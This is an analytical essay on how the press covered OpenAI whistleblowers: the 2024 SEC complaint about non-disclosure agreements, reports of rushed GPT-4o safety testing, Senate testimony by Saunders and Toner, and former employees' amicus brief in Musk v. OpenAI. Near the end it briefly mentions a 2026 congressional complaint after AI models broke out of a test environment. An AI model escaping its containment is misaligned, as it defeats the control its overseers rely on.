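Grassley's office then gave the letter to other outlets. Reuters published *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) on 14 July. The Associated Press had a copy by 15 July, and ABC News ran its report as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Law360 received a copy the same day. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reproduced the text.

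"Leaked" is an odd word for this letter. Grassley's staff told the Associated Press that the whistleblowers had given it to his office themselves, and Kohn's firm linked to a redacted copy in a press release dated the same day as the Post's story, with a contact for interviews. The letter is no less genuine for that, but readers might have imagined an official secretly giving it to a reporter against everyone's wishes.

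Every outlet had the same letter from the same office, usually with the same quotation from Grassley about a "chilling effect". Each could confirm what Kohn had alleged, but having a copy of the letter did not corroborate what was in OpenAI's contracts. The SEC told Reuters, Law360, Legal Dive and Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a submission exists. Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded, but the paper could not determine whether an investigation had begun.

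### "Illegally"

The Post's headline was "OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI NDAs Barred Staff from Airing Safety Risks, Say Whistleblowers* (2024), which left "illegally" out of its own headline. Other outlets handled the charge differently. The table includes *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) from Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy-minded news site.

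| Outlet | How it worded the charge | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 13 July | OpenAI "illegally barred staff", according to whistleblowers | Full statement from a named spokesperson |
| Reuters, 14 July | "allegedly restrictive" agreements | No immediate response |
| Associated Press, in ABC News, 15 July | Asks the SEC to investigate "whether" OpenAI illegally restricted workers | No immediate response |
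| Law360, 15 July | OpenAI "allegedly" required agreements that discouraged reporting | No immediate response |
| Legal Dive | Agreements violate whistleblower protections, attorneys "contend" | Repeats the statement given to the Post |
| Business Insider, 17 July | "potential rule violations" | No response |
| Whistleblower Network News, 15 July | "Illegal NDAs" in the headline, with no attribution for "illegal" | None |

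The Post attributed the word "illegally" properly, but the rest of its headline was misleading. "Airing safety risks" sounds like telling the public, which a company can often forbid by contract. Kohn's letter was about reports to the authorities, as the article's first sentence made clear. Another Post headline, *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, was worse because "stopped" suggests that somebody tried to report a danger and failed. The four allegations concern what the contracts said, so Kohn did not need a blocked report to make his case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) correctly named the SEC as the intended audience but also implied that actual reports had been prevented.

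Reuters hedged on whether OpenAI's agreements had been restrictive, which nobody seriously doubted by July because the company had already dropped its non-disparagement terms. The open question was whether the restrictions covered communication with regulators and so broke the law. The Associated Press correctly hedged on that question instead, using the word "whether".

The press should have read OpenAI's reply more closely. Spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not deny that earlier contracts had required consent or a waiver of awards. Changing the exit papers addressed only one of the four allegations, and KBR had to pay even though it fixed its wording. A policy that protects disclosures also gives limited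 reassurance to someone who has signed a contract that contradicts it. Reuters, the Associated Press, Law360 and Business Insider received no reply from OpenAI and did not report Wong's statement to the Post, which left their readers with the impression that OpenAI had nothing to say.

The most confident accounts came from people with a stake in the case. Kohn's firm stated as fact, and in the present tense, that OpenAI's "illegal employment contracts block employees" from raising concerns with regulators. Whistleblower Network News, whose website sells Kohn's book, repeated the firm's line about "four documented violations" nearly word for word. Kohn also chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group that later cited the complaint. A reader could easily have counted these as three independent sources.

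Kohn's client or clients might also have qualified for a financial award if the SEC fined OpenAI. The Post explained that OpenAI had allegedly made its staff waive such awards, but did not mention that the people complaining could receive one. Their financial motive matters less than it would in a story about a private conversation, because a contract's wording is the same no matter who provides it. However, readers had only the lawyer's description of the contracts.

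### Rushed tests and three anonymous people

The day before its story on the SEC letter, the Post published another about OpenAI, which the Sun Journal also ran. It relied on three people "familiar with the matter", who feared retaliation, rather than on a document. They described how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model it launched in May 2024, in the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework. They said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began.

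Readers had no emails or test records, and could not tell whether these people had seen the tests themselves. The article quoted two critics by name, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Both had complained about OpenAI's general practices, but the article did not quote either of them on the GPT-4o tests.

The best evidence came from OpenAI itself. A representative of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken place in a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but he thought a week was enough. The team had done dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities and agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. He denied that the team had "skirted" the tests but said of the experience, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson,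 said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

The story based on anonymous sources had better support for its central fact than the SEC story, which was based on a document. Both sides agreed that the tests took one week but disagreed about whether that was long enough. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle that without the test results and some idea of how long proper testing would have taken. In the SEC case, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the most important contract terms.

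The headline again went further than the article. Grassley (2024), a letter discussed below, quotes it as "OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test". The source had said that the company failed "at the process", and the article reported that staff had expected the model to pass, but many readers would take the headline to mean that GPT-4o had failed a safety test.

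Other outlets could do little except repeat the story. An online copy of The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* refers to the three people as "an anonymous source". A reporter who doubted the Post's account of the SEC letter could ask Grassley's office for a copy, but had nobody to ask for the names of the three people.

### How Grassley combined the two stories

Soon after the two Post articles appeared, five senators led by Brian Schatz sent Altman a letter, dated 22 July, that asked twelve questions and cited both articles among its sources (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). The senators asked about testing by independent experts, and whether OpenAI would drop any other contract terms that could punish critics, such as a bar on selling equity.

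Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August and made several mistakes in describing the Post's 12 July article. He wrote that it quoted "multiple employees admitting" that OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Both words came from one company representative, who used "squeezed" about the timing and "skirted" in a denial. Grassley also wrote that, according to the article, the episode had prompted current and former staff to speak out. The Post had mentioned the June letter just after describing employees' dismay, but did not say that one caused the other. A reader who saw only Grassley's letter would think that OpenAI's staff had admitted evading safety tests.

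Grassley's questions were much better than his summary. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. The second question was especially well chosen because the answer would show whether anyone had sought the consent that the agreements allegedly required, and whether OpenAI had refused it. He gave the company until 15 August to reply. All three questions arose from the contracts, and none was about the rushed tests of GPT-4o, which had made the letter more alarming.

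Grassley's office gave the Post the whistleblowers' letter, and Grassley then cited the resulting article when he wrote to OpenAI. The newspaper investigation and the Senate inquiry both started from Kohn's letter, though someone who saw one follow the other might think that two institutions had separately found a problem.

### No known result from the SEC

By December 2026, no SEC action against OpenAI over these agreements had become public. Because the agency has refused to comment, it is unclear whether it never opened an investigation, closed one quietly, or still has one under way. An answer to Grassley's third question would have resolved much of this uncertainty, but none has become public.

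Neither Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, written in 2025 or later, nor the National Whistleblower Center's *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from 2025, reports an outcome of the complaint. Both organizations supported the complaint and would have had every reason to publicize a success. The law firm wrote only that OpenAI "claims to have addressed" its agreements. Both pieces use the complaint to argue for Grassley's bill. Grassley became more careful in his wording, and in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* his office referred to AI companies' "alleged use" of restrictive agreements.

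The outlets that reported the letter in July 2024 do not appear to have found out what became of it. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) covered a different matter involving OpenAI and the SEC, the company's planned share offering. Ten state attorneys general wanted the SEC to examine possible conflicts between Altman's personal investments and OpenAI's business.

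Whistleblower law was in the news again that October, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who pointed out that California's whistleblower protection does not cover people who go to the press. On that reading, a whistleblower who still worked at OpenAI in July 2024 would have had more protection for the complaint to the SEC than for the anonymous interview with the Post.

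## Testimony to the Senate in September 2024

On 17 September 2024, two former OpenAI insiders testified publicly and under oath before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They spoke under their own names, whereas the people behind the SEC complaint, which the press had reported two months earlier, stayed anonymous and spoke through a lawyer. The hearing's full title was "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses.

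### The witnesses and the oath

William Saunders, who had signed the June letter, had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became superalignment, and had resigned in February 2024. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when she left as Altman returned. Margaret Mitchell had researched AI ethics at Google and now worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He now taught at Berkeley and had helped draft two California bills on election deepfakes.

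Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, had all four witnesses stand and swear to tell the truth (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Under section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly tells a congressional inquiry a material falsehood can go to prison for up to five years, whether or not they are under oath. A sworn witness can also face a perjury charge. Both offences depend on what the speaker knew or believed, so an honest mistake is not a crime. Saunders would therefore have taken a serious legal risk if he had invented a security flaw at OpenAI, but almost none if his predictions turned out to be wrong.

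Only the oath put real pressure on the witnesses to be accurate. Nobody from OpenAI was on the panel, and each senator had about five minutes for questions. The subcommittee's two leaders also supported the witnesses. Blumenthal introduced them as experts "of conscience and conviction". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, contrasted them with the executives who had testified earlier, saying those executives always seemed to have a financial interest in what they were saying.

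Axios (2024) had pointed out a week before the hearing that non-disclosure agreements do not stop people from giving information to Congress. But anything a witness says at a public hearing also reaches the press, the public and the company's competitors. Toner told Hawley that she would elaborate only as far as she could without breaching confidentiality. Blumenthal said that he respected those limits, and the senators did not press her to go further.

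### What Saunders claimed

Saunders read a short statement and submitted a nearly identical version in writing. The spoken statement lasted only a few minutes but contained very different kinds of claims.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise it | First-hand observation | Vox had already confirmed it from documents, and Altman had conceded the equity provision |
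| For long periods, he or hundreds of colleagues could have stolen GPT-4 | First-hand observation | OpenAI, or an auditor with access to its security records |
| OpenAI chose release dates first and fitted the safety work around them | First-hand observation, stated generally | OpenAI, launch by launch; former colleagues in part |
| The superalignment team's leaders resigned after struggling for resources | Partly first-hand | Anyone could confirm the resignations; only OpenAI had the figures on resources |
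| AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years | Forecast | Nobody before September 2027 |
| OpenAI will not make responsible decisions about AGI on its own | Opinion | Nobody, directly |

The forecast got the most attention. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders based it mainly on o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He had trained for years for an international programming competition, and he told the senators that o1 had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own. He also called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the announcement, so he was probably relying on what the company had published about o1.

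Saunders was more precise at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal invited the witnesses to guess when AI would be as smart as people. He put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 per cent or more, and added that it would probably take longer. That is much milder than "AGI in three years". It is also very hard to prove wrong, because a 10 per cent estimate is consistent with September 2027 passing without AGI. People may not even agree on whether AGI has arrived, since OpenAI's definition, which he quoted, depends on whether AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

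His claim about security was much more concrete. He testified that for long periods while he was at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. (In the transcript he says "employees", which is broader.) OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so at least some of this presumably happened late in his time there. He did not say that anyone had stolen anything. He also did not explain what the vulnerabilities were, how he knew about them, or whether he had reported them or OpenAI had fixed them, and no senator asked. Any of those answers would have given reporters something specific to ask OpenAI about.

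When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders attributed OpenAI's weak security to its goal of "maintaining research velocity". He said the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they would slow its researchers down. On testing, he described a company that promised customers a shipping date and then decided how much safety work to do in the time left, "subject to office politics".

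That second description closely resembles what three anonymous people had told The Washington Post in July about the rushed tests of GPT-4o. Saunders had left the company before those tests took place, so he could speak only about its earlier behavior. His account is useful evidence of a habit, but it doesn't establish what happened with GPT-4o.

Saunders told the senators that he had resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Outsiders can't verify his reasons for leaving, but they were consistent with his earlier criticism of the company. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that he and Kokotajlo had written to a California state senator that OpenAI's objections to an AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith". He also attached the June letter to his written testimony. He described it as signed by himself "and other OpenAI employees",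 leaving out the two signers from Google DeepMind, as several news outlets had.

### Toner on what insiders believe

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, discussed AGI, the subject on which she thought the views of people inside the leading AI companies and people in policy circles differed most. She wrote that people in Washington usually treated AGI as science fiction or marketing, while many scientists and engineers at the companies were entirely serious about building it. These scientists and engineers thought they might succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three. Many of them also believed it could be incredibly dangerous.

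Toner's claim is about what people believe, and it would be true even if all of them were wrong about AGI. It is also easier to check than most of what Saunders told the senators. Toner gave some evidence in a footnote, quoting Altman on a worst case of "lights out for all of us" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Saunders, who had held a different position at OpenAI, supported her claim by testifying that many people inside the company talked about timelines like his. The footnote doesn't show how common these views were among ordinary researchers, which would take a survey to establish.

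AGI mattered less to the other two witnesses. Mitchell told Blumenthal that she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean in an AI system, and suggested that companies would do better to build systems for specific tasks. Harris thought the date of AGI might not matter much to the senators, because the rules he wanted for deepfakes and biased algorithms were largely the same ones that people worried about extinction wanted.

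Toner had said earlier that year that Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Hawley read out Altman's 2023 statement to the same subcommittee that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts and put robust monitoring in place. He asked Toner whether that was accurate. She answered that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", and that the real questions were how much was enough and who decided. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said that it depended on how fast its research advanced. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were not.

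Hawley gave her an easy opportunity to accuse Altman of misleading the Senate, and she declined it, which makes the rest of her testimony more believable. Her answer was also newsworthy because one of Altman's best-known critics had accepted under oath that his description of OpenAI's safety work could be defended. TechTarget and The Decoder published the fullest news reports discussed below, but neither mentioned her answer.

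Reporters also had to be careful about where Toner's examples came from. She had written that her time on the board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", and Blumenthal asked what she had in mind. She gave two examples, an early GPT-4 launch by Microsoft in India and the testing of GPT-4o, and said that the press had already reported both. She had left the board before the GPT-4o testing, so a news story that cited her testimony as confirmation of the reports about it would have been relying on earlier press coverage.

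### How outlets reported the hearing

The Hill's *Former Google, OpenAI employees testify before Senate on AI regulation* was a short page built around a video of the hearing. It opened with the danger of AI-generated fakes in the presidential election, then 49 days away, and did not report anything a witness said. Election deepfakes came up often at the hearing, particularly during Senator Amy Klobuchar's questioning, but Saunders and Toner had come to talk about other things. The Hill also described the panel as former Google and OpenAI employees, which fits only Mitchell and Saunders. Harris came from Meta, and Toner had been a director of OpenAI, not an employee.

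TechTarget, a trade publisher for people who run company technology, gave a much fuller account in *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, which led with the threat from AGI and the lack of federal rules. The word "associates" in the title was a careful choice that covered both Saunders and Toner, but the article was less careful with Saunders's argument. He had criticised OpenAI for putting speed ahead of rigorous testing and, separately, for weak security. TechTarget reported that the rush to release products "also leaves vulnerabilities" that foreign adversaries could exploit, but Saunders had not said that the rush caused the weak security. The article also ran two of Toner's sentences together inside quotation marks, omitting her estimates of when AGI might arrive.

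Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) led with the need for government oversight. It quickly picked out Saunders's security claim, but cut his reference to hundreds of colleagues, so that the vulnerabilities "would have allowed me (...) to bypass access controls". A reader of the shortened quotation might imagine one unusually skilled or trusted researcher, when Saunders was describing a weakness that much of the technical staff could have used.

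The Decoder's headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, accurately quoted Saunders's forecast and attributed it to a former employee. Neither The Decoder nor TechTarget reported his later answer, in which he estimated the probability at 10 per cent at least and said it would probably take longer. Haggstrom (2024) quoted that answer at length in *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, a post on a personal blog. The website Geeky Gadgets presented the forecast as inside information, writing that Saunders had "revealed" that OpenAI was closer to AGI than people had thought. He had in fact given his opinion of what might follow a public announcement.

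The Decoder made two further mistakes, both evident from the transcript. It reported that Toner had described cases of companies ignoring safety concerns, without explaining that she was repeating published reports. It also said the experts had "unanimously" called for six policies, but that list was Toner's. The other witnesses supported some of her policies, especially whistleblower protection, and had their own lists.

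Specialist publications took up whistleblower protection. Whistleblower Network News published *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) a week after the hearing. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who had attended the hearing and previously worked on whistleblower protection, listed it first among the witnesses' recommendations. The Princeton post mistakenly credits Harris with Toner's analogy about credit card fraud.

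In October, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter rules, based an opinion piece for TIME on Toner's testimony. He wrote that "whistleblowers from leading AI companies" had warned of rapid progress towards AGI. Saunders had done so, but Mitchell doubted that AGI was a useful idea.

Neither TechTarget nor The Decoder told readers that the witnesses were under oath, though "testified" may suggest it to some people. The legal risk of lying was the main difference between this testimony and an interview, and readers deciding how far to trust a claim about stolen AI models might have wanted to know about it.

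### Less attention than the June letter

The New York Times, The Washington Post, PBS NewsHour, WIRED and TIME all reported the June letter within days. Staff-written reports of the September hearing from the wire services and the large national newspapers are hard to find. Some may exist, but the hearing made a smaller impression than the letter, even though its witnesses were more exposed than the letter's signers. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited Roose's article about the June letter when they wrote to Altman in August.

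The most likely reason is that no outlet had exclusive access to the hearing. Roose had interviewed several signers before the letter came out, so he could publish a story nobody else had. Every reporter can cover a Senate hearing at the same time, which gives editors little reason to hurry. The hearing was also not unusual, as Senator Blumenthal's office had announced it in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress.

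The testimony also contained little news. Saunders had been criticising OpenAI by name since June, the exit agreements had been public since May, and Toner drew her examples from newspapers. The main exception was the security claim, but it lacked the details needed for a story.

The hearing was also harder to sum up in one line than the June letter, which the Times could reduce to the word "reckless", because it covered many topics and four sets of worries. Besides AGI, the senators asked about watermarks, paying journalists, online privacy, China and sexual images of children. Harris criticised Hugging Face for hosting copies of an image model trained partly on abuse material. Mitchell, who worked there and was on the same panel, replied that she had not known and would like to follow up. Haggstrom was delighted by how well the two witnesses concerned with catastrophe got on with the two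 concerned with present-day harms, since the two camps often accuse each other of wasting time. Such agreement is good for legislation, but it gave reporters less to put in a headline.

Formal testimony can make a lively story. In October 2026, former insiders appeared before the New York City Council, a much less powerful body than the Senate, and Fortune ran a full story. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) led with their warnings, including one that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". Toner had made nearly the same point in 2024, when she called current safety methods "bandaids, not fundamental fixes", but none of the headlines above mentioned it. By 2026 the public was paying far more attention to AI. Gioino also had a confrontation to report, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google faced questions too and could not say how big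 the risk was, whereas the Senate had heard from only one side.

Senators kept inviting insiders to testify. A few days before the New York hearing, Kokotajlo (2026) told a different subcommittee, this one chaired by Hawley, that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of AI companies automating the whole research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Like Saunders's forecast, this is a judgement his old job qualified him to make, but no document can confirm it.

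### What became of the security claim

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Saunders's claim about stealing GPT-4. TechTarget carried no reply from the company. The Decoder printed an OpenAI statement from July denying that the company had taken shortcuts in testing GPT-4o, which a skimming reader could easily have mistaken for a response to the hearing. By contrast, OpenAI had sent several outlets a statement about the letter in June, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* was among the articles that carried a response.

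In the July letter from Senator Schatz's office, before Saunders testified, senators had asked OpenAI whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity and what it was doing to keep out malicious actors and foreign adversaries. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon replied in general terms that OpenAI was committed to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage" and that staff had ways to raise concerns.

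Another former employee had made a similar complaint. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report from that July, revealed that an outsider had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees about the breach but not the public or the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, then sent the board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, and he said it was for leaking. A spokesperson told the Times that his security concerns were not the reason and that the company disagreed with many of his claims.

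This makes it more plausible that security at OpenAI was weak in the period Saunders described, but it does not corroborate what he said. Saunders was talking about employees, while the hacker was an outsider who, according to the Times's two anonymous sources, never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Aschenbrenner's memo, as the Times described it, was about foreign theft in general and did not mention a flaw that let employees bypass access controls.

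The best later evidence came in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces the opening of that article, which relied on several people close to the company. They said OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to a summary by The Decoder, staff could now reach only the projects they had clearance for, and OpenAI protected the files that contain its models by keeping internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection.

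These restrictions imply that OpenAI thought its staff had previously had too much access, which fits Saunders's account well. But he testified that hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls to reach GPT-4's files, which is a different problem from OpenAI giving them permission to use the files. The Financial Times's sources also gave corporate espionage as the reason for the changes, and nothing in their account connects the changes to his testimony.

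OpenAI's security came up in Congress again in September 2026, when Casar (2026), a member of the House, complained to Altman of "significant security errors". He was writing about a different weakness, after models had broken out of a test environment. More than two years after Saunders testified, nobody has publicly confirmed or refuted his claim about GPT-4, though OpenAI could probably settle it from its own records.

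## The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, Saunders and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The judge could order OpenAI to act, which the senators who heard Saunders testify in September 2024 could not do.

### Musk's case

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it roughly $45 million and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company and Altman, claiming they had taken his money on a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and then broken that promise. Since 2019, OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares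 in the new company but no longer control it. Musk asked the court to block the change while the case went on. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win, though she said she could hold an early trial.

Musk also had business reasons to want OpenAI held back, so anyone who took his side in the case risked looking like his ally. He had started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Two days before the former employees filed their brief, OpenAI countersued, accusing him of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down.

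### What the twelve argued

Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who had represented the group behind the June 2024 letter, filed the request. All twelve former employees gave their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright had also signed the June letter. The other eight were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Jeffrey Wu.

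Outsiders normally need a judge's permission to file an amicus brief in a federal trial court, so the twelve former employees submitted a proposed brief with a motion for permission to file it. They argued that if the nonprofit gave up control, it would "fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*, a copy of CNBC's report).

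Much of their case rested on OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the fullest press account of the brief, the signers argued that a company controlled by shareholders could not credibly make that promise. Shareholders would lose money if OpenAI stopped competing, so they would want it to race ahead, perhaps cutting corners on safety. The Decoder also cited Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

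Reuters' *OpenAI restructure* (2025) reported the signers as saying that executives had repeatedly stressed to them how much OpenAI's structure mattered to its mission. They also said that OpenAI had used the structure to recruit people, particularly those worried about AI safety. Some had reportedly turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit to keep OpenAI honest.

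Anyone can check the Charter and Altman's testimony, but only people who were there can confirm what executives told staff. Twelve named people gave this account together, and it fits what OpenAI was telling the public at the time. When the company set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter ahead of their own financial stakes. The twelve were not a random sample of OpenAI's staff, since people who joined for the mission and later felt let down were the most likely to sign, but OpenAI did not dispute their account of what it had told them. Whether those assurances legally prevented the company from changing its structure is a separate question.

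### Markov's declaration

Markov added a three-page declaration. People normally sign federal court declarations under penalty of perjury, so he took a greater legal risk than someone giving an interview. He wrote that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his part in OpenAI's exit agreements.

Markov's reasoning began with a 2024 staff meeting where Altman denied having known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company papers with Altman's signature on them. Markov concluded that Altman had lied and was therefore probably lying about other important things, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. Markov had come to see the Charter as a "smokescreen" for attracting idealistic staff.

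Markov could testify to what Altman told staff, but the signed papers left it unclear what Altman had known. Even if Altman did lie about the exit agreements, that would be weak evidence about what he thought of the Charter. The declaration shows why Markov stopped trusting Altman, but it adds little to what Vox had already established about the agreements.

Readers also needed to know about Markov's conflicting interests. His new employer, Anthropic, was a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Fortune that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), the Fortune article, reported both his job and his equity. Futurism mentioned only his job at Anthropic, and The Decoder mentioned neither, calling him a former OpenAI researcher.

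Futurism also wrote that staff had to sign the non-disparagement agreements early in their time at OpenAI, but the company had presented them to people who were leaving.

### "Back Musk" or "oppose the overhaul"

Headline writers could accurately present the former employees who filed the brief as supporting Musk or as opposing the restructuring.

Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) presented the brief as support for Musk, as did CNBC's report, which said the former employees "support Musk's case". Futurism went further and described Markov as "joining Elon Musk's campaign" against Altman. Firstpost's headline, *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), was wrong because the former employees had not sued anybody, though the article correctly described a proposed amicus brief.

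Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) presented the former employees as having their own position, with Musk's lawsuit as the context. TechCrunch's headline, which Slashdot reproduced in *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025), did much the same, but the first sentence of TechCrunch's article called the brief "in support of Elon Musk". Bloomberg Law described the twelve less helpfully, as "data scientists and technicians", whereas Goldman reported that most had held jobs in AI safety, alignment research or policy. Readers would give more weight to the views of people with that experience on whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises.

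OpenAI and Microsoft had asked the judge to throw out Musk's claims, and the twelve former employees' motion was, according to its title, in support of his opposition to that request. The headline from the legal news service MLex, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), was the most accurate press description of their position, though it would have meant little to most general readers.

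Fortune's headline reported that twelve former employees had "asked to be heard" and that "one calls Sam Altman a 'person of low integrity'". The word "one" mattered because only Markov made that remark, the harshest in the filing. In The Decoder's headline, "former OpenAI employees" said that Altman misled them, but the article attributed that accusation only to Markov. The press had similarly attributed Kokotajlo's charge of recklessness to the whole group in June 2024. TechCrunch was still making a version of that mistake when it wrote that both Kokotajlo and Saunders had warned of a "reckless" race.

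"Back Musk's lawsuit" was a fair description of the motion, since the twelve chose to file on Musk's side of a pending case when they could have written to a newspaper or a regulator. But supporting someone's legal argument does not mean supporting the person, and Markov tried to separate the two, writing on X that the nonprofit needed to keep control of the for-profit and that this had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". The Decoder reported his comment at the end of its article. Reuters and CNBC included no such statement from the signers.

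Some readers did assume that the twelve were acting for Musk. In the comments under Slashdot's excerpt, one person called them "friends of Elon Musk" instead of friends of the court, and another asked what they were getting out of it. A third replied that the twelve were supporting the lawsuit, not Musk. The excerpt left out Markov's statement about his savings, which would have answered the second commenter's question. A few comments on a technology site are weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

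### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI sent much the same statement to several outlets. The company said that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would not change. It also said the for-profit arm would have the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". It did not comment directly on what Markov had written about Altman.

The first part did not answer the brief. The twelve had objected that the nonprofit would lose control, which OpenAI agreed would happen, not that it would disappear. Reuters handled this well by explaining, alongside the statement, that investors were pressing for the change and that OpenAI had to finish it by the end of the year to secure a $40 billion funding round. In return, the nonprofit would own a stake that grew more valuable as the company did. That is a real argument for giving up control, and readers could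 weigh it against the brief.

The comparison with Anthropic and xAI was weaker, because neither company had used nonprofit control to recruit staff. Mentioning where the former employees now worked also encouraged readers to suspect a rival's influence. This was reasonable to raise about Markov, but it had no bearing on what the Charter said.

### The refusal

On 1 May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees leave to file their brief. She did so in the first footnote of *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, which allowed some of Musk's more than a dozen claims and dismissed others. She wrote that the proposed brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to decide.

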